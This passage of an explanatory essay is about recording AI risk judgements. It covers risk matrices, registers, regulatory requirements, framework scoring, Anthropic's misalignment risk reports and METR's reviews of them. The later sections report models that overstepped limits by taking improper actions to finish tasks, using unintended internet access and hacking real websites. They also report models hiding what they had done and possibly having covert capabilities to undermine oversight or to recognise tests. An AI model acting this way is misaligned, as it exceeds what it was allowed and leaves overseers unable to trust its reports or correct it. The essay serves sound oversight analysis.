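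Here is how this changes the earlier example. Let a likelihood rank of 1 mean 0.01% to 0.1%, with 4 as the top rank, and let an impact rank of 1 mean $1 million to $10 million, with as many further ranks as the losses require:

| | Financial collapse | Data leak |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.1% to 1% (rank 2) | 10% to 100% (rank 4) |
| Loss | $10 trillion to $100 trillion (rank 8) | $10 million to $100 million (rank 2) |
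| Total | 10 | 6 |

The collapse now ranks first, and the four-point gap implies a difference of roughly 10,000 times, reasonably close to the true 3,000. The method is still inexact because each cell covers a tenfold range of both probability and loss, so expected losses within a cell can differ by a factor of 100. Two risks whose totals differ by one point may therefore be in the wrong order, but risks that differ by two or more points are always ranked correctly.

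*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a risk matrix designed for AI. Most of its likelihood levels are a factor of ten apart, running from better than 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100 million. A further level for near-impossible events starts at 1 in a trillion, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The six levels of harm begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for money, jobs, the environment and other kinds of damage. The multiple between levels grows towards the top because Wisakanto and colleagues expect the effects of AI to cascade through society.

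A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. The financial collapse gets a 6 and the data leak a 4, which puts them in the right order. A catastrophe that kills at least 500 million people stays at level 6 even if its probability is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million, whereas it would have been green on the ordinary five-by-five matrix.

The table can still reverse a ranking. A 50% chance of 15 deaths gets a 4, and a 1-in-5-million chance of 4 million deaths gets a 5, although the expected number of deaths is 7.5 for the smaller accident and 0.8 for the larger one. Someone who thinks catastrophes deserve extra weight might welcome this, but it would be better to state the weight openly so that others can disagree with it.

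Wisakanto and colleagues also changed the rating process. Assessors estimate independently, compare their assumptions if the estimates are far apart, and record their evidence and reasoning. If they still disagree, the highest estimate stands. This guards against complacency, but it also lets the most worried assessor set the rating. If the five people who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% in the earlier example didn't change their minds, the rating would be 50%. The workbook was still in early user testing when Wisakanto and colleagues described it, so nobody yet knows whether different teams using it would reach similar ratings.

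Krisper would drop matrices and have assessors give ranges for probability and loss, combine them by simulation, and plot the chance that losses exceed each possible amount. SaferAI uses a similar method for cyberattacks. It is the better method for any risk that could be catastrophic, though it takes far more work than can be done in an afternoon's meeting.

A company that isn't ready for that can at least write the probability and the loss next to the score. This takes no extra data if the bands have numerical limits, although managers sometimes object that they lack the data for a precise probability. Anyone who gives a likelihood rating of 1 has already claimed that the chance is below 1%. Writing "0.9%, $10 trillion" beside the green square lets the next reader see that the square shouldn't be green.

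## How risk registers and company reports record a judgement

A heat map usually summarises a longer document, the risk register. People who never met the experts have to rely on what was written in it when they set budgets, plan for emergencies or, in an AI company, decide whether to release a model.

### What goes into a register

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose vocabulary many risk managers use, defines a risk register as a record of information about identified risks and leaves the choice of columns to the user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology offers a template for cybersecurity in its 2020 report IR 8286. The columns cover the risk's description and category, its likelihood and impact, a rating that combines the two, the planned response and its cost, the owner and the status. A company adapting this for AI would need at least six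 fields:

- The scenario names a cause, an event and a consequence, such as "criminals use our model to disable a payment network, at a cost of over $1 billion".
- The inherent rating is the risk before controls.
- The controls are whatever makes the event less likely or less harmful.
- The residual rating is the risk that remains with the controls in place.
- The owner, in ISO's definition, has both accountability for the risk and the authority to manage it.
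- The review date is when somebody has to look at the entry again.

Inherent risk, the risk before controls, is harder to define for an AI model than for a warehouse, where assessors can imagine the building without sprinklers. An AI model "before controls" could mean one without filters on its answers, one without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, or one that anybody can download and alter. These could have very different risks, so the entry has to specify which controls the assessors imagined removing.

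The gap between the inherent and residual ratings also shows how effective the company believes its controls are. If it puts the probability at 20% before controls and 2% after, it is claiming that they prevent 90% of these events, which a tester could try to disprove. A drop from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale doesn't specify what share of events the controls prevent, so it can't be tested in this way. Managers can also easily make their controls look more effective by exaggerating the inherent rating.

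Ownership is also easy to fake in a risk register. A head of security who can't delay a product launch does not own the risk of launching it, even if the register lists them as the owner.

### Ten experts and one amber square

Suppose an AI company asks ten people for the probability that, in 2027 or 2028, criminals using its model will cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single cyberattack. The estimates allow for the company's existing controls:

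| Group | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Four employees | 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2% | 1% |
| Six outside specialists | 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 20%, 30% | 6.5% |
| All ten | | 3% |

The company uses the same hypothetical bands that made the financial collapse green. A 3% chance gets a likelihood rating of 2, and a loss of over $1 billion gets an impact rating of 5. The panel's median before controls was 12%, which gets a 3. The register therefore reads:

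| Risk | Inherent | Controls | Residual | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cyberattack | 3 × 5 = 15 (red) | Misuse safeguards | 2 × 5 = 10 (amber) | Security team | December 2027 |

The arithmetic is correct, and the mean of the ten answers, 7.35%, falls in the same band as the median. But if each person had filled in the register alone, one would have rated the residual risk green, seven amber and two red. The amber square also does not show that the outsiders' median was more than six times the employees'. A board might want to know this before asking the employees to review the entry.

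The row also omits the reasons for the answers. Suppose the two people who answered 20% and 30% expected another developer to release an equally capable model that anyone could download, and thought criminals would use it to learn how to get around this company's safeguards. If that release happens in March 2027, the company should reconsider immediately, but someone reading only the row would not know to do so before December.

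A fuller entry for the same risk might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario and threshold | Criminals use our model in a single attack that causes over $1 billion of damage and would probably have failed without it |
| Period | January 1, 2027 to December 31, 2028 |
| Before controls | Median 12%, assuming no misuse safeguards but no public access to the model's weights |
| With present controls | Median 3%; middle half of answers 1% to 8%; full range 0.5% to 30% |
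| Who judged | Four employees (median 1%) and six outside specialists (median 6.5%); private estimates after one discussion |
| Main evidence | Hacking tests, two past incidents and one study of how much the model helps beginners |
| Dissent | Two outsiders gave 20% and 30% because they expect a comparable downloadable model |
| Conditional estimates | 8% if such a model appears by mid-2027, 1.5% if not; chance that it appears, 25% |
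| Owner | Head of security, who can delay a release |
| Reopen within two weeks if | A comparable downloadable model appears, testers defeat a main safeguard, or an AI-assisted attack costs anyone over $100 million |
| Otherwise review | Every three months |

The conditional estimates are a check on the total, since 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 1.5% = 3.1%, although medians don't have to add up this neatly. The company can also use the conditional estimates when the downloadable model appears, by changing its estimate to 8% that day. The panel can discuss the details later.

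The middle half of 1% to 8% measures only how much these ten people disagree, not how unsure each of them is.

A company could write full entries, with statements of dissent, only for risks whose consequences might reach the top band, including those rated green because they are unlikely. Ordinary risks, such as a leaking pipe, could stay as single rows. A company with 200 risks can't write a full entry for each, and its board would not read them all.

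### How the UK register treats AI

The UK's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified government assessment. The January 2025 edition covers 89 risks, from pandemics to the failure of the electricity grid. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after they exclude highly unlikely variations. They rate that scenario on a five-by-five matrix. The top impact level starts at about 1,000 deaths, a thousandth of the death threshold in the 272-expert Delphi study.

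The matrix has no square for AI. The 2023 edition discussed AI as a chronic risk, a continuing challenge that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security, rather than a sudden emergency. In July 2025 the government published a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, which covers 26 such risks, including AI.

Including AI in the ratings for other risks is sensible for some of what AI does. If AI makes cyberattacks easier, officials can raise the rating for cyberattacks, much as they would if criminals became better organised. A separate AI entry would count the same attack twice. But a reader can't tell how much of the cyberattack rating comes from AI, or what rating officials would give if AI improved quickly.

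It suits a sudden loss of control much less well, because no older entry would cover such an emergency. The worst-case rule also excludes the unlikely extremes that the existential-risk tournament asked about. The register gives no rating for the risk of extinction from AI, but this does not mean that the government considers the risk negligible.

The register also uses a five-year horizon for accidents and natural hazards but a two-year horizon for deliberate attacks. An attack with a 3% chance over two years has about a 7.3% chance over five if the rate stays constant (1 − 0.97^2.5), so assessing it over five years would move it from the 1–5% band to the 5–25% band.

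Even so, the British entries are much better than the company's amber row, because they describe the scenario, the main assumptions and what an emergency response would require.

### What Europe and California require

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, or in another adequate format. It may be quantitative, qualitative or something in between, and the chapter's examples include a single word such as "moderate".

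The amber row would therefore be an acceptable format under the chapter, which is stricter about the reasoning. Before a company puts a model on the market, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and what safety margin it has allowed. The report must also describe what conditions would make that explanation no longer hold, and how the company made the decision, including whether outsiders contributed. These requirements cover the reasons, the triggers and part of the "who judged" field in the fuller entry. Companies must also assign responsibility for owning each risk, and assign separate responsibility for overseeing and checking the work.

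California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It doesn't require them to state a probability. The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of the harms it lists, but doesn't give a probability at which a risk becomes material. A developer that puts the chance at one in a thousand and another that puts it at one in a million could both decide that the risk isn't material.

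| | EU code, safety chapter | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and severity | Required, but a word or a score will do | No set format |
| Reasons | Why the company considers the risk acceptable | Summary of the assessments and their results |
| What would change the answer | Conditions under which the reasons fail | Any criteria that trigger an update of the framework |
| Outsiders' part | Whether their input informed the decision | How far third-party evaluators took part |
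| Who reads it | The AI Office, with public summaries where necessary | The public, with redactions for trade secrets and security |

The EU's regulator therefore sees more than the public does. In California, a company must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without defeating their purpose. It must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, and these may include models unknown outside the company.

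A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. A vaguer framework is harder to break, so the law gives companies some reason to promise little.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues measured how much the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies promise, scoring them on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian company that develops AI models for businesses, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low scores are only partly due to nobody knowing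 how to do better.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Controls and other treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The bottom row matters most for recording a judgement because it includes risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. Every company scored below 25% on defining one. They tended to write that risks must not be "severe" or must stay "acceptable", without a number or any other condition that an outsider could check. Without a stated tolerance, a company has nothing to compare a residual rating of 3% with, and it can decide that 3% is acceptable after seeing the rating.

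Other industries worked out long ago who should own a risk, but few AI companies have copied them. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero, and only Anthropic documented a similar post. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for big decisions like pausing development, and it was often unclear who made the final decision or held a veto.

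Each percentage is a weighted sum of 65 judgements, so a score four times as high as Cohere's doesn't show that Anthropic is four times as safe. The benchmark comes from a 2025 proposal led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so companies with a different approach to risk management score lower by design. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies commit to in their documents, and a company's behaviour might be better or worse than its commitments. Their detailed findings, such as the absence of numerical tolerances, are more useful than the ranking because anyone can check them by reading the frameworks.

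The scores are also a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi describes the new version as a plan that the company can change at any time, and complains of broken promises. Version 3.0 also introduced risk reports every three to six months, which are supposed to give a candid picture of the overall risk. An assessor using the same criteria might well mark Anthropic down for weaker commitments and up for openness. Stelling and colleagues had already found companies weakening commitments between versions without clear justification, which is hard for outsiders to notice when nobody publishes a log of the changes.

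### Anthropic's "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed public example of a company recording such a judgement. Its 186 pages cover three threats: models that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings (misalignment), the automation of research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model known only as "Model 2". As of July 15, 2026, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from their misalignment as "low".

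That was a step up. The wording had been changing for almost a year:

| Report | Models covered | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models | "Very low" |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | "Very low", but higher than before |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | "Low" |

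In April, Anthropic put the risk in the same category as before but higher within it, because its scale had no word for the difference. With a number, the company could have recorded a rise from, for example, 0.01% to 0.03%. On the verbal scale, the risk could have grown by a tenth or tenfold between October and August and the four ratings would look the same.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the August report, thezvi points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" or "medium". Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it was more uncertain after recent cybersecurity incidents. Thezvi leaned towards "medium". They had much of the same evidence, and it is impossible to say whether they disagreed about the risk or only about what the words mean.

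The argument behind the rating is far more structured than the rating itself. Anthropic divides misalignment into three kinds: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations ("pervasive"), and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances ("context-dependent"). The risk from each kind is

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

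This is the same kind of decomposition that SaferAI uses for cyberattacks, but with words instead of numbers. Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take those phrases to mean 1% and 70%, which gives a 0.3% chance of unmitigated harm (1% × 30%). Another might take them to mean 5% and 55%, which gives 2.25% (5% × 45%). Their estimates differ by a factor of 7.5 before either reader has considered how bad the harm would be.

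Most of the evidence is that Anthropic has looked for catastrophic problems and not found them. It cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to misbehave, and tests of the new models' behaviour. In April it did report misalignment, describing models that took improper actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, hid what they had done. It did not think this implied a significantly higher risk of serious harm.

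The report's argument depends heavily on the first of its eight main claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without getting caught. Anthropic acknowledges that several of the other claims would fail if this one did. In its tests, the models were poor at concealing their reasoning and actions, but a model with strong covert capabilities could hide them in a test. Anthropic lists models' awareness of tests among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities will change suddenly as models grow.

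Thezvi's best objection cites an evaluation in which models had unintended internet access more than 141,000 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Because it missed this, the company can't rely too heavily on the claim that it would have noticed something worse.

It is harder to say who made the judgement. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the October 2025 version, had four named authors and two named internal reviewers. One reviewer, Evan Hubinger, later gave a figure of over 10% for human extinction, mostly about future systems. That figure is compatible with the "very low" judgement only if the latter is limited to its date and the models it covers. The August report appears under the company's name. Anthropic's policy lets the chief science officer,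 the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, block major advances in capability at certain points. The Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but thezvi notes that it did not.

### What METR's reviewers made of it

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess in October was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

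Those two positions are compatible. A doctor may think a patient is probably healthy and also think the scan was too blurred to show a tumour. How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on how often the test finds what it is looking for. Suppose someone starts with a 5% probability that a model has a dangerous form of misalignment, and Anthropic's checks find none. If the checks would catch it 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.5%. If they would catch it only 30% of the time, it falls to about 3.6%:

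0.05 × 0.7 ÷ (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95) = 3.6%

The word "low" could cover both results. The reason for the rating matters more than the number, because a rating based on limited capabilities is no longer valid once those capabilities improve. A register entry would need a trigger such as "reopen before using any substantially more capable model". Anthropic now reviews models before it deploys them internally, though with less time and with evidence mostly from earlier versions of the model. By the time METR's review appeared, the July assessment was three months old and Anthropic had newer models.

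Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included examples that the public version left out. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's feedback. That is reassuring about this review, but if Anthropic had vetoed a more critical one, readers would not have seen it.

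METR has since had better access. On October 15, Anthropic began to give six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools as its own risk assessors, and it has no veto over what they publish about risk, according to the Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the public still can't see most of the reasons for METR's judgement or for Anthropic's.

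The same project shows how a numerical threshold can help. Anthropic's policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by AI doing the research, as an early warning. Anthropic thought its models had sped up progress by less than that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Nobody can measure the pace of progress very precisely, so the threshold didn't settle the question, but it let the two sides state exactly what they disagreed about, which the word "low" had not. Others can also hold Anthropic to the threshold, unless Anthropic redefines it. Thezvi expects AI companies to redefine a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and the August report had already revised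 the wording of this one.

Outside review can also change the record. In May, METR (2026) found that the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review alongside the original to reflect changes Anthropic planned to make to the public report. Readers can compare the two reviews to see what the criticism changed, whereas readers of most risk registers cannot see what led a rating to move from amber to green.

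These are still the opinions of one evaluator about one company. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns against talk of "auditing" safety when companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. An auditor can check whether a company has $10 billion in the bank, but has much less to check in a risk rating of "low".

### Who can overrule whom

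OpenAI and Google DeepMind organise their records around capabilities instead of an overall level of risk. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. One report covers the capability results and another covers the safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework compares models with "critical capability levels". Before general release, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

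Recording a capability level makes part of the judgement easier to check, because the level comes with a description and tests. Someone still has to judge how much harm the level implies, and a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the call was. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. That is a good way to act under uncertainty, provided the record shows that the classification was a precaution and not a finding.

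| Company | Main thing recorded | Who decides | Who can stop or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall risk for each threat, in words | Company leadership | Chief science officer, chief executive, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, at set points |
| OpenAI | Capability level, and whether safeguards are sufficient | Leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The board, which has a safety and security committee |
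| Google DeepMind | Whether a model has reached a critical capability level, and the case for release | Internal governance bodies | Other governance bodies within Google |

Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders decide and can reject the advice or act without waiting for it. The board can then reverse their decision. The specialists who know most about the evidence therefore can't stop a release themselves, and the board, which can, depends on what the specialists and leaders tell it. The arrangement works only if the advisory group's dissent reaches the board in writing, because a board that receives only the word "sufficient" has little reason to ask who disagreed.

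Google DeepMind's approval bodies are all inside the company that wants to sell the product. Anthropic's Trust is, at least on paper, the most independent body in the table, because its members have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's powers are hard to judge until it uses them, and on the August report it didn't use even the mildest, which was to ask for a second opinion.
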